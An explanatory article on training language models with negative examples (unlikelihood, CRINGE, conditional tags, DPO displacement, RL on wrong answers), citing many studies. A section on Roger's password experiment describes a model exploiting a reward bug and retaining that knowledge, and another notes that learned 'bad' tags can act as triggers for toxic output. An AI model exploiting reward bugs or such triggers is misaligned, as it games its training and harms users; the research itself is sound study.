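Unlikelihood training and gradient ascent differ most when the unwanted token is already rare. At a probability of 0.01, the gradient that lowers the token's score has size 0.01 under unlikelihood training and 0.99 under gradient ascent. Gradient ascent therefore pushes the score down almost as hard as it can, even though the model rarely produces the token.

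In a toy example with a two-token vocabulary, the unwanted token starts at a probability of 1%, and the scores are changed by the full gradient ten times. Unlikelihood lowers the probability to about 0.8%, and ascent lowers it to about two in a hundred billion. For most purposes that further drop is useless. In a real model, each of those updates also changes weights that the model uses for every other text, so the damage can spread. The ascent loss has no minimum at which this would stop, because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero. The unlikelihood loss has a minimum of zero, and its gradient shrinks as the loss approaches it.

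*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on real models, as ways to reduce claims in summaries that the source does not support. Four models with 1 to 8 billion weights summarised news articles and chat conversations, and GPT-4o marked the passages in the summaries that were inconsistent with the source. In one conversation, Robert offers to pick up balloons and asks Pam to text him the shop's address. A model trained only on faithful summaries wrote that Robert would help "by providing the address", while the model trained with unlikelihood wrote that he asked for it.

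The models trained with ordinary loss on summaries without errors. On summaries with errors, only the marked tokens carried a loss, either unlikelihood or gradient ascent, and the other tokens served only as context, as if masked. A third method, task vector negation, fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on faulty summaries and subtracts part of the resulting weight change. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings of how consistent the new conversation summaries were with their sources (higher is better).

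| Model | Faithful summaries only | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 4.04 | 4.09 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 4.17 | 4.18 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 4.53 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.73 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.76 |

Unlikelihood improved all four models by at least 0.13, while ascent helped very little. Ascent worked only with a weight of about 0.01 on the faulty summaries, leaving 0.99 for the faithful ones, and larger weights could destroy a model's ability to write coherent text. Unlikelihood gave consistent improvements with weights as high as 0.7, a difference one would expect from the two methods' gradients. Huang and colleagues suspect that unlikelihood did better because it tolerates larger weights, since a model can't learn much from errors that get little weight.

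The size of the improvement is less certain, because GPT-4o both marked the errors and rated the results, and the researchers didn't check its markings rigorously. AlignScore, a separate automatic measure, also improved for all four models under unlikelihood training, but BARTScore, another such measure, improved for two and got worse for two. Huang and colleagues also didn't compare the penalty with training on the faulty summaries and leaving only the marked errors out of the loss, although they cite earlier work by Goyal and Durrett that treated unsupported facts this way.

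Work on this use of the loss continued in 2026 with *Improving the Faithfulness of LLM-based Abstractive Summarization with Span-level Unlikelihood Training*, a paper at TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language technology. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) list it in *From Interpretability to Control*, a survey of the workshop's six editions. Truthfulness was the fastest-growing topic across those editions.

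### Where the probability goes

Unlikelihood loss penalises unwanted tokens but doesn't specify what the model should write instead. When it is used alone, most of the probability removed from an unwanted token goes to other tokens that were already likely.

This can even make a good alternative less likely. Suppose the unwanted token has probability 0.1, a second token has 0.8, and a third, which would be the best choice, has 0.1. The gradients on the second and third scores are about −0.089 and −0.011, so both scores rise, but the second rises much more. Probabilities depend on the differences between scores. After one gradient descent step with a learning rate of 1, the probabilities become about 0.085, 0.820 and 0.095, so the third token is less likely even though its score rose.

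Li and colleagues saw a version of this in a dialogue task where the model is given a Wikipedia passage to draw on. Penalising copied phrases cut copying from 44.1% to 22.9% of word sequences, but repetition within replies rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. Penalising both copying and repetition brought each below its starting level, though copying fell only to 31.3%.

The choice of candidates also matters in this kind of task, because a good reply needs some words from the passage and penalising all of them would be counterproductive. In *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) penalise only the passage word to which the model currently gives the highest probability, and exempt the correct next word. They also multiply the penalty by a factor that rises from 0 to 2 as the word's probability rises from 0 to 1. They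 do this partly because earlier work raised the concern that a heavily weighted penalty might lower the probability of the correct word late in training.

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, respond to the missing alternative by supplying one. A dataset of bad replies rarely indicates which word should have stood in place of each bad one, so their method takes a suggestion from the model. At each position in a bad reply, it looks at the model's k most probable tokens other than the one in the text and samples one of them according to its probability. The loss is then

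log(1 + exp(a₋ − a₊)),

where a₋ is the score of the unwanted token and a₊ the score of the sampled one. It is small when the alternative scores well above the unwanted token and large in the opposite case.

The gradient on the unwanted token's score is p₋ / (p₋ + p₊), its share of the pair's total probability. The sampled token's score gets an equal push upwards, and no other score changes. In the example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, sampling the second token gives gradients of +0.67, −0.67 and 0.

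The strength of CRINGE's push therefore depends on the probability of the alternative token. If an unwanted token and 99 others each have a probability of 0.01, unlikelihood pushes the unwanted token down with a force of 0.01 and CRINGE with a force of 0.5. Against an alternative with a probability of 0.5, CRINGE pushes the same token down with a force of only about 0.02. So CRINGE mainly works to make the unwanted token less likely than its alternatives, and unlike gradient ascent, its push weakens after that.

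CRINGE's weakness is that it takes the alternative from the model being corrected. After "called her a worthless", the likely replacements for "idiot" include other insults, and CRINGE may promote one of them. Adolphs and colleagues partly address this by repeating the process. After a round of training, the model writes new replies, a classifier labels them good or bad, and the labelled replies join the training data for the next round. An insult that the first round promoted can become a negative example in the second. They compared CRINGE with unlikelihood training and several other methods on safe replies, contradictions and open-ended conversation. One round of CRINGE beat most of the other methods, and the repeated version did best overall on all three tasks.

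### When no single word is at fault

The loss that Li and colleagues use penalises every word of a contradictory line, including words that are fine in themselves. For example, "I have never owned a pet" is wrong only because the speaker has already mentioned two cats. Many good replies also begin with "I have", so the ordinary loss on compatible lines has to offset the penalty on those words.

The gradient makes this worse because unlikelihood training pushes hardest on the tokens with the highest probability, and in a contradictory sentence those often aren't the ones that cause the contradiction. If the model gives "I" a probability of 0.6 and "never" a probability of 0.05, the penalty pushes "I" down twelve times as hard, although "never" produces the contradiction. CRINGE also penalises every token in a bad reply, so it doesn't solve this problem.

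In the summaries that Huang and colleagues collected, the marked errors made up between 8% and 43% of the tokens in a faulty summary, depending on the model and the kind of source. Marking the faulty passage helps because a penalty on the whole summary would have fallen mostly on correct text. But the words in a marked passage may be wrong only in context. "Providing the address" would have been correct if the subject had been Pam. The loss lowers the probability of those words after "Robert", and the model has to learn from many such examples that the error was in who did what.

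Another option is to score the whole text instead of labeling tokens. In *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) argue that negative examples can be hard to construct for some faults, such as a toxicity level that a classifier assigns to a complete text. They added reinforcement learning to sequence-level unlikelihood, rewarding continuations more the less they repeated themselves. In small GPT-2 models with greedy decoding, repeats fell from 5.6% with unlikelihood alone to between 0.5% and 0.9%, and perplexity stayed about the same. The reward brought no improvement with nucleus sampling over the top 90% of probability mass, where unlikelihood alone had already reduced repeats to 0.6%.

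When a text scores below average, the reinforcement learning update amounts to gradient ascent on every token the model wrote, with a weight that depends on the score. This didn't wreck the models, perhaps partly because the texts came from greedy decoding, which picks the model's most probable token at each step. Few of those tokens had the tiny probabilities at which ascent does the most harm. The reward still doesn't identify which words caused a low score, so the model learns that only from how scores differ across many texts.

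Developers of assistants now rely mainly on methods that judge whole responses in this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Direct preference optimization skips the second model and trains on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Each pair includes the acceptable alternative that unlikelihood training lacks, but the label applies to the whole response. Huang and colleagues did not compare their method with direct preference optimization, so it is unclear whether marking the exact errors is worth the extra work.

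## One pretraining experiment that compared filtering, unlikelihood and labels

The tests of unlikelihood so far compared the penalty with ordinary training or with another penalty. A developer who can tell good text from bad could also drop the bad text, or keep it and label it as bad. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried all three approaches from the start of pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Every model used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the recommended amount for that size based on scaling research.

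### Scoring the text

The researchers chose three kinds of unwanted text that software can score: toxic language, personal information, and Python code that breaks PEP 8, the language's style guide. They took 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of text, for the first two kinds and 1.5 million Python files from GitHub for the third.

They scored prose sentence by sentence and code line by line. A classifier called Detoxify estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. Other tools counted items of personal information (such as names and phone numbers) or style violations per character. The reward R for a sentence or line is the negative of its score, so the best possible reward is 0. The same tools later scored the models' output, so an insult that Detoxify can't recognise would have been missed in both training and testing.

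### Six training objectives

In the table, p(s) is the probability the model assigns to a sentence or line s given all the text before it, and t is a threshold on the reward.

| Objective | Loss on s |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −log p(s) |
| Filtering | −log p(s), but only in documents whose average reward is above t |
| Unlikelihood | −log p(s) if R(s) is above t, otherwise −α Σ log(1 − p(x)) over the tokens x in s |
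| Conditional training | −log p(tag, s), where the tag is "good" if R(s) reaches t and "bad" if not |
| Reward-weighted regression | −exp(R(s)/β) log p(s) |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The same, with R(s) minus the model's own estimate of the reward in place of R(s) |

Filtering kept only the best-scoring quarter of the documents, so the model went through them about four times to reach the same number of tokens. The researchers give these figures in a forum post about the work, also called *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*.

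Conditional training keeps the ordinary loss on all the text and inserts a special token, a good or bad tag, before each sentence or line. The loss also applies to the tags, so the model learns to write them. To generate text, the researchers put the good tag at the start and set the probability of the bad tag to zero. According to their forum post, only about the safest 5% of sentences got the good tag. Most sentences with the bad tag were therefore harmless.

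The two regression methods give worse text less weight without removing it. For toxicity, reward-weighted regression used a β of 1, so a sentence with the maximum Detoxify toxicity score still had a weight of exp(−1), or 0.37, compared with 1 for a harmless one. This remaining weight probably explains why the method only slightly reduced toxic output.

### Results on the three tasks

The researchers scored 4,096 short texts that each model wrote without a prompt. They measured capability partly by how well each model predicted text written by a much larger model, GPT-3 for prose and Codex for code. For the adversarial test, another model, InstructGPT, wrote prompts meant to provoke bad output over ten rounds, with earlier successful prompts as examples.

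The ordinary model's texts had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, and those from the model trained with conditional training averaged 0.0011. Unlikelihood also reduced toxicity substantially, and the model trained with it resisted adversarial prompts better than those trained with any other objective. The most effective prompt against the ordinary model, a short string of obscenities, drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96. The highest average for any prompt was 0.16 with conditional training and 0.008 with unlikelihood.

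But the unlikelihood model also did very badly on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where conditional training slightly beat ordinary training. Some of the unlikelihood model's robustness may come from general damage to the model, since a model that can't follow a passage will also be bad at continuing an insult. The threshold probably contributed to this damage. Unlikelihood penalised sentences with a toxicity probability above about 0.0008. Conditional training used a slightly stricter cutoff of 0.0006, which only 5% of sentences met, so the unlikelihood penalty must have fallen on many ordinary sentences.

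On personal information, unlikelihood showed the opposite pattern. It did not hurt performance on LAMBADA, but it reduced unwanted output only slightly and was the least robust objective under attack. One possible reason is that its gradient is proportional to the probability of the penalised token. A name or a digit in a phone number is one of many possibilities, so the model gives each a low probability and the penalty has little effect. The penalty may work better on insults because their vocabulary is smaller and more predictable.

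Conditional training reached a score of 0.0013 on this task, and its average under attack stayed well below the ordinary model's. But the most effective prompt listed against it, a run of numbered email addresses, scored 0.058, higher than the 0.036 for the most effective prompt against the ordinary model.

On code, filtering produced the fewest style violations, followed by conditional training. Unlikelihood again helped only slightly, with its weight α set to 0.01 instead of the 1 used for the other tasks. It also had the lowest scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Filtering was the only alternative to match ordinary training on HumanEval when each model had 100 attempts per problem, but it lost the most capability as measured by the comparison with Codex. A developer who cares about working programs would probably trust HumanEval over that comparison.

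Conditional training was the only alternative to ordinary training that no other method beat, on any of the three tasks, at both avoiding unwanted output and staying similar to the larger model.

Korbak and colleagues also fine-tuned the prose models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models don't have to generate text for these tasks, so the scores measure what they have learned about language apart from what they tend to write. The table gives average scores.

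| Objective | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Most differences in the right-hand column are too small to interpret. In the left-hand column, unlikelihood clearly lowered the score. The two regression methods lowered it more, but their toxicity runs used batches of 1,024, while the other objectives used 64. For the same number of tokens, they therefore made one-sixteenth as many updates. Both methods did much better on personal information with the smaller batch, so their low scores may be due more to the batch size than to the loss.

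### Why a label can cost less than a penalty

Suppose a tenth of the sentences beginning "The user called her a" are insults. The next word is "worthless" in 20% of the insults and 0.1% of the rest. A model with ordinary training should learn to give the word a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. If tags mark the insults, the model can learn the two rates separately. It then writes "worthless" 0.1% of the time when given the good tag, without any loss that lowers the word's probability.

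Korbak and colleagues applied unlikelihood to whole sentences, so it also penalised harmless words that the ordinary loss was teaching the model to write elsewhere, as it does with contradictory lines of dialogue. Tagging avoids this conflict because the whole sentence is a correct example of what follows the tag for bad text.

The model uses the same weights after either tag, so what it learns by predicting bad text can still help it read such text in normal use. Korbak and colleagues argue that the tags separate learning about text from learning to produce it, and they cite the GLUE results. Those results are weak support for toxic text in particular, because GLUE doesn't test whether a model recognises an insult, and filtering did nearly as well with three quarters of the documents missing.

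Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe the effect of a label with a formula. If f is the kind of text, such as an encyclopedia article or a forum post, a model without labels must predict

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, f) p(f | context),

where the sum runs over the kinds of text. The last factor is a guess from the context, so whoever writes the context can change it. A few rude lines make rude text seem more likely. Supplying f replaces that guess with the developer's choice.

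In the toxicity experiment, however, the good tag was just another token in the context. Nearly every training sentence had its own tag, but in the adversarial test the model got only one good tag, placed before the attacker's prompt. A prompt that resembled text that followed bad tags could outweigh the good tag, which may be why the attacks kept improving over all ten rounds.

### The unwanted behaviour stays in the model

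Conditional training teaches the model to produce bad text when given the bad tag. Korbak and colleagues confirm in the comments on their forum post that their models tend to do this with toxic text. A developer who offers the model only through a website can block the tag. A developer who releases the weights can first delete the tag's representation, but an attacker may be able to find a substitute or train a new one.

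*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports similar evidence. When no label was present, its models preferred safe answers over reckless ones more strongly than their base models did. Adding the label they had learned shifted the log-probability margin back towards the reckless answers by 32 to 72, a very large change on a logarithmic scale. Filtering does not leave a label that can trigger bad text in this way, although a filtered model may still produce bad text for other reasons.

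### Labels in larger models

These results date from 2023 and come from very small models, and Korbak and colleagues were unsure whether they would hold at a billion weights or more. Labels worked better when used throughout pretraining than when added near its end. On personal information, where lower scores are better, conditional training from the start scored 0.0013, switching to it halfway through ordinary pretraining scored 0.0018, and switching for the last tenth scored 0.0023. However, the models that switched late also saw less labelled text, and introducing the new tags made them worse for about 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shorter period of labelled training. Part of the gap may come from that disruption rather than from unwanted behaviour that was hard to unlearn.

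Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used a label in models with 1.7 billion weights. They inserted copies of one warning token at random places in unsafe passages, amounting to 5% of the passage's length, and put none in safe text. During generation, the software produces several candidate continuations at each step, checks how likely the model is to write the warning token next, and discards the half with the highest probability. This uses the model's ability to predict bad text to avoid generating it, without a "good" tag in the prompt.

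Maini and colleagues measured how often harmful requests succeeded after all models had safety training and then some fine-tuning on school maths, which tends to weaken that training. The success rate was 38.8% for a model pretrained on raw web data. Pretraining only on the safest documents raised it to 43.8%, which they attribute to a lack of exposure to unsafe patterns. Adding rewritten versions of unsafe documents, examples of refusals and moral lessons reduced it to 20.0%, and the full method with the warning token reduced it to about 8%.

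When the warning token appeared only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%. Maini and colleagues conclude that labels need to be in pretraining. But the model labeled only in fine-tuning had standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten documents and refusals, so the gap between 30% and 8% overstates the effect of the label's timing. The drop from 20.0% to about 8% is a better estimate of the label's effect, though it also includes the benefit of the search.

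Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) followed up in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* by starting all the interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. Starting at 20% or 60% often produced the most robust model under standard decoding, but starting at 0% worked better when decoding steered towards safety. Earlier starts also made it easier for linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, to separate safe from harmful examples. The interventions therefore changed the model's internal representations as well as its output, though the experiment doesn't show how much of that change came from the labels.

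*Introspective X Training* (2026) extends labels beyond safety by starting each document with a quality rating or a written critique. The rating counts toward the loss in pretraining, as Korbak's tags did, but is masked from the loss in fine-tuning.

Castillo and colleagues instead moved the label out of the text. Their 3-billion-weight model has a second network that reads a list of features, drawn from a vocabulary of 844, that should be present or absent in the next stretch of text. The main network can read from this channel, but the text can't alter it. They tested the model by asking for a concept in the reply and letting an attacker add words to the request meant to remove it. Under one such attack, the model kept 92% of its concept score, compared with 26% for a similar-sized Qwen model that received the concept in its prompt. An older model fine-tuned to follow such prompts kept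 85%, so training explains much of that gap. When the attacker could optimise the added input directly against the model's weights, the model with the separate channel kept 81%, compared with 33% to 42% for models fine-tuned on the same steering data.

These tests measured whether a requested concept survived, not whether the model avoided toxic or private text. Labelling at this level of detail also takes a lot of computation. Castillo and colleagues reused 54 billion labelled tokens nearly ten times, and estimate that labelling enough text to avoid the repetition would take about half as much computation as the pretraining.

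## Passwords learned from examples the model was trained not to produce

Conditional training deliberately teaches a model to write bad text after a bad tag. A penalty is meant only to make unwanted text less probable, but a model can sometimes learn to write text it has seen only in penalised examples. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) found that a small model guessed certain passwords slightly better than chance, although every training example containing them had pushed their probability down.

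Roger was worried about a more serious version of this. Suppose that, during training, a model exploits a bug in its developer's software to get a high reward. The developer doesn't know how to fix the bug, so they give the attempt the lowest possible reward instead. The model may then memorise the bug to avoid exploiting it, and later use that memory elsewhere, for example when someone asks it for code with bugs. Roger calls this kind of memory negative knowledge.

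### The password experiment

Roger used Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights. Each password was a random sequence of 16 tokens from a set of 26, and the word "regular" or "reverse" came before it. The main data set had 2,560 fixed passwords, each repeated 60 times. The model also trained on other random passwords that each appeared only once.

| Passwords | Training after "regular" | Training after "reverse" |
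|---|---|---|
| Random, seen once | More likely | None |
| Reversed (2,432) | Less likely | More likely |
| Held-out (128) | Less likely | None |

The test was whether the model would write the held-out passwords after "reverse", which no training example had rewarded.

Training had three phases. In the first, the model learned to write random passwords after "regular", using the ordinary next-token loss. Since these passwords have no pattern, the best it could do was give each of the 26 tokens a probability of 1/26, or 3.8%.

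The second phase used direct preference optimization (DPO), with a random password as the preferred response and one of the 2,560 fixed passwords as the rejected one. The DPO loss is

−log σ(β [log p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)]),

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and p₀ is the probability from a copy of the model saved before DPO. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, is a constant. The loss falls when the model widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected response. During this phase, Roger froze the weights in the second half of the network.

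In the third phase, the model learned to write the reversed passwords after "reverse". Training from the first two phases continued, so the model still had to avoid all 2,560 fixed passwords after "regular".

Roger then measured the probability of each token in the held-out passwords after "reverse", given the true tokens before it. In the third phase, the average peaked at 13% above chance, or about 4.3% per token instead of 3.8%. The result held over eight runs and was statistically significant. Over 16 tokens, this makes a complete password about seven times as likely as chance, but chance is about one in 4 × 10²², so the effect has no practical use to an attacker, who could not obtain a password by sampling from this model.

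### How a penalty can store a password

The penalised passwords use the same tokens as the random ones and follow the same word, so the model can tell them apart only by their sequences. Suppose a penalised password begins with k, t, b, w. Most of the 2,560 passwords have a three-token opening that no other shares, so "k, t, b" is usually enough to identify one. To make w less likely after that opening, the model has to store the fact that w comes next. Anyone who can see the model's probabilities could then find w by looking for the token whose probability is unusually low.

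The word "reverse" might make the model use this memory to produce the passwords instead of avoiding them. Roger illustrates this with a simple circuit in which one part recalls the next token and another multiplies the result by −1 after "regular" and by +1 after "reverse". The third phase trains the model to switch the sign for the reversed passwords. If the switch applies to everything the model has stored, the held-out passwords also become more likely.

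That circuit would recover every held-out password, but the model fell far short of this. In the comments on his forum post about the experiment, *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger says he wouldn't bet on such a precise mechanism. He suggests that training on the reversed passwords may simply leak into the held-out ones.

Roger reported each run's highest score. On that measure, random passwords, the main control, scored slightly below chance. So neither luck in taking the highest score nor a general effect of the word "reverse" explains the above-chance result for the held-out passwords. The model must have stored something about those passwords themselves.

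The effect needed fairly special conditions. It disappeared when Roger removed the two prefixes or left the second half of the network unfrozen in the second phase. Without the freeze, the model could store the passwords in its last layers, perhaps in a form that only lowers output scores and can't be reused in other contexts. Roger expects this to matter less in much larger networks, but he hasn't shown it. The effect also appeared in only some of the Pythia models he tried, and only when the held-out passwords made up less than 25% of the fixed set. It is unclear why, since holding out 25% would still leave 1,920 passwords from which to learn the switch. Even in the successful runs, the model used its negative knowledge only temporarily.

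Roger distinguishes this from jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks usually draw out what the model learned in pretraining, whereas these passwords appeared only in penalised examples. He recommends that developers limit sensitive information in training data even if it always gets the lowest reward, or show that the effect is very unlikely in their case. Masking the loss on private strings (covered in a later section) at least removes the incentive to memorise them in order to avoid them.

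There seem to be few direct follow-ups. The closest later work, *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), trained models on insecure code surrounded by warnings not to use it. These models wrote vulnerable code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for models trained on the code directly and a baseline of 16.7%. The training did not penalise the code, so the experiment doesn't test Roger's mechanism.

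### Preferring "No" to "Never" and getting "Yes"

A penalty also changes the probability of text it wasn't aimed at. Unlikelihood training moves most of the freed probability to tokens that were already likely, and with DPO even the preferred response can lose probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. If the preferred response falls from a probability of 0.4 to 0.1 while the rejected one falls from 0.4 to 0.001, the loss still decreases, but almost 90% of the probability is now on other responses.

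They demonstrated this with a single prompt containing a statement, and the model had to say in one word whether it agreed. After some ordinary training on the preferred answers, they applied DPO to that prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" reduced the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained. When the two answers were opposites, the preferred one still lost probability, but mostly to harmless variants, such as lowercase "yes" when "Yes" was preferred to "No".

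This happens because a model scores each token by multiplying its representation of the text so far, number by number, with that token's list of numbers and adding up the products. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the representation in the direction of the "No" list minus the "Never" list.

As a simplified example, suppose each list has two numbers, one for negation and one for emphasis. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.2, −1). A step in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 1.24 and that of "No" by 0.2, but raises that of "Yes" by 0.2. The subtraction cancels the negation that "No" and "Never" share, leaving a direction that points slightly towards "Yes". Training also changes the lists in a way that favours "No", so the result depends on which effect is stronger.

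The same problem can undermine safety training. Razin and colleagues had two models write two responses each to a set of unsafe requests, then trained the models with DPO to prefer refusals. Because the models already refused most of the time, both responses were refusals for over 70% of the requests, and a separate model chose which one to prefer. After DPO, the refusal rate on these requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on new requests fell by similar amounts. The researchers trained the models only to refuse, so a deliberate trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

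Their analysis predicts more displacement when the model represents the two responses similarly. To measure this, they add up the model's representations across each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the inner product of the preferred response's sum with itself. This score correctly ranked groups of training examples by how much displacement they caused, while the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding ordinary loss on the preferred responses also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less.

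### Penalising what was already unlikely

The harm from a penalty also depends on how likely the penalised text was to begin with. The table shows one step of gradient ascent, with a learning rate of 1, for a vocabulary of four tokens. In both cases, the three acceptable tokens start in the ratio 3:1:1.

| Token | Likely error, before | After | Unlikely error, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
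| Unwanted | 50% | 32.6% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Best-scoring alternative | 30% | 43.6% | 59.4% | 68.9% |
| Each of the other two | 10% | 11.9% | 19.8% | 15.4% |

If the unwanted token starts with a probability of 50%, all the alternatives become more likely. If it starts at 1%, the penalty frees less than one percentage point, yet the leading alternative gains more than nine points, nearly all of them from the other two acceptable tokens.

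Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. It gets worse as the unwanted token becomes less likely, and also when the model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens. The rejected half of the DPO loss acts like gradient ascent, with a strength that shrinks as the model learns to separate the two responses, but this may not be enough to prevent squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images, attributes squeezing to rejected responses that are too easy, because their gradient can stay large after the loss has become small.

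The "No" and "Never" result has a different cause from squeezing. When both responses are single words after the same prompt, the push on the preferred word cancels the squeeze. Longer responses soon diverge. Each rejected token then follows words the preferred response doesn't contain, so no preferred token in the same context offsets the penalty.

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights, trained on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, rephrased versions of both, and unrelated text. In longer DPO runs, all of these became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most probable next token at every position of the preferred response. The log-probability of that sequence rose from −113 to −63, a larger increase than ordinary training had produced for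 the preferred responses (−130 to −90).

They suggest that this concentration on a few tokens makes a model more likely to repeat itself. Welleck and colleagues set out to fix that fault, and their penalty fell mostly on words the models were very likely to write, so there was a lot of probability to move.

To fix this, Ren and Sutherland first train the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses with ordinary loss, then apply DPO, so the rejected responses are no longer unlikely when the penalty begins. Before DPO, ChatGPT rated the resulting model's answers above the standard model's in 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO over the data, ChatGPT rated them higher in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 60%. Training the model to produce the worse responses first therefore made it easier to train the model away from them.

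### Learning from wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. The model made eight attempts per problem, and a program checked each answer. To measure the effects of correct and wrong attempts separately, they had one version learn only from its correct attempts and another only from its wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts. MATH is a set of competition problems, and AIME 2025 is a harder exam.

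| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with the PPO algorithm | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, correct attempts at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, the model trained only on its incorrect attempts gained 12.5 points in single-attempt accuracy, almost as much as with standard training. It also kept its ability to find a solution within 256 attempts, while the model trained only on correct attempts lost some of that ability. The AIME scores for 256 attempts are less informative because the exam has 30 problems, so the increase from 46.7% to 53.3% is two problems.

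Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the gradient. In their analysis, the push on a wrong token is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. An unlikely token therefore gets only a weak push, as in unlikelihood training. This is to be expected when a model learns from its own attempts, because it rarely produces an unlikely error and so is rarely penalised for one. The push is also weak when p is close to 1, which protects ordinary grammar in a wrong solution. Training on a problem stops once the model no longer gets it wrong.

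Since the freed probability goes mainly to likely tokens, the method helps only if the model already gives good ones high probability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63% of the MATH problems at its first attempt before this training, which suggests that it often did. In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its long reasoning mode off. Training on wrong attempts alone raised its MATH score to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reached with that mode on, while training on correct attempts alone brought no improvement. They conclude that penalties refine existing knowledge, and they recommend their method for models that are already strong.

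### When a penalty helps and when it does harm

The source of the penalised text matters partly because it affects how likely the model is to produce that text. Zhu and colleagues' models made new attempts throughout training, so they were penalised for mistakes they were currently prone to make. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) reports that a simple reinforcement learning method substantially lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on school maths as the attempts used for training came from a model less and less like the current one. DPO did better on the same task.

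Even a model's own attempts can become outdated, because large training systems often generate text with one copy of the model while updating another. *ASymPO* (2026) analyses the case where a wrong answer has become much less likely by the time the update uses it. Without a correction, the penalties for wrong answers can outweigh the rewards for correct ones, and training can collapse.

Examples a model wrote itself can still harm it, as the refusal experiment showed. Razin and colleagues' models wrote both the preferred and the rejected responses, though only once, before DPO began. Responses from a range of other models, labeled by people, caused no displacement. The contrast between the preferred and rejected responses seems to have mattered more there than who wrote them. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) finds both risks in its analysis of agents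 that use tools, where wrong attempts do more damage to correct ones if the model assigns the wrong attempts low probability or represents them similarly to the correct ones.

This makes it harder to choose good negative examples, because similar ones can also be the most instructive. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to write plausible but incorrect reasoning. These results may both hold because a near miss in maths contains a real error, while two refusals may differ only in wording, which gives the model nothing useful to learn.

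Training on a good alternative matters more when the model is unlikely to find one itself. *EAPO* (2026) studied answers to open-ended questions and found that training on only good or only bad samples made the model worse. Giving bad samples five times the weight produced the highest reward but large fluctuations late in training. *BAPO* (2025) argues that rewarding good attempts is often more efficient, since a model early in training produces far more bad attempts than good ones.

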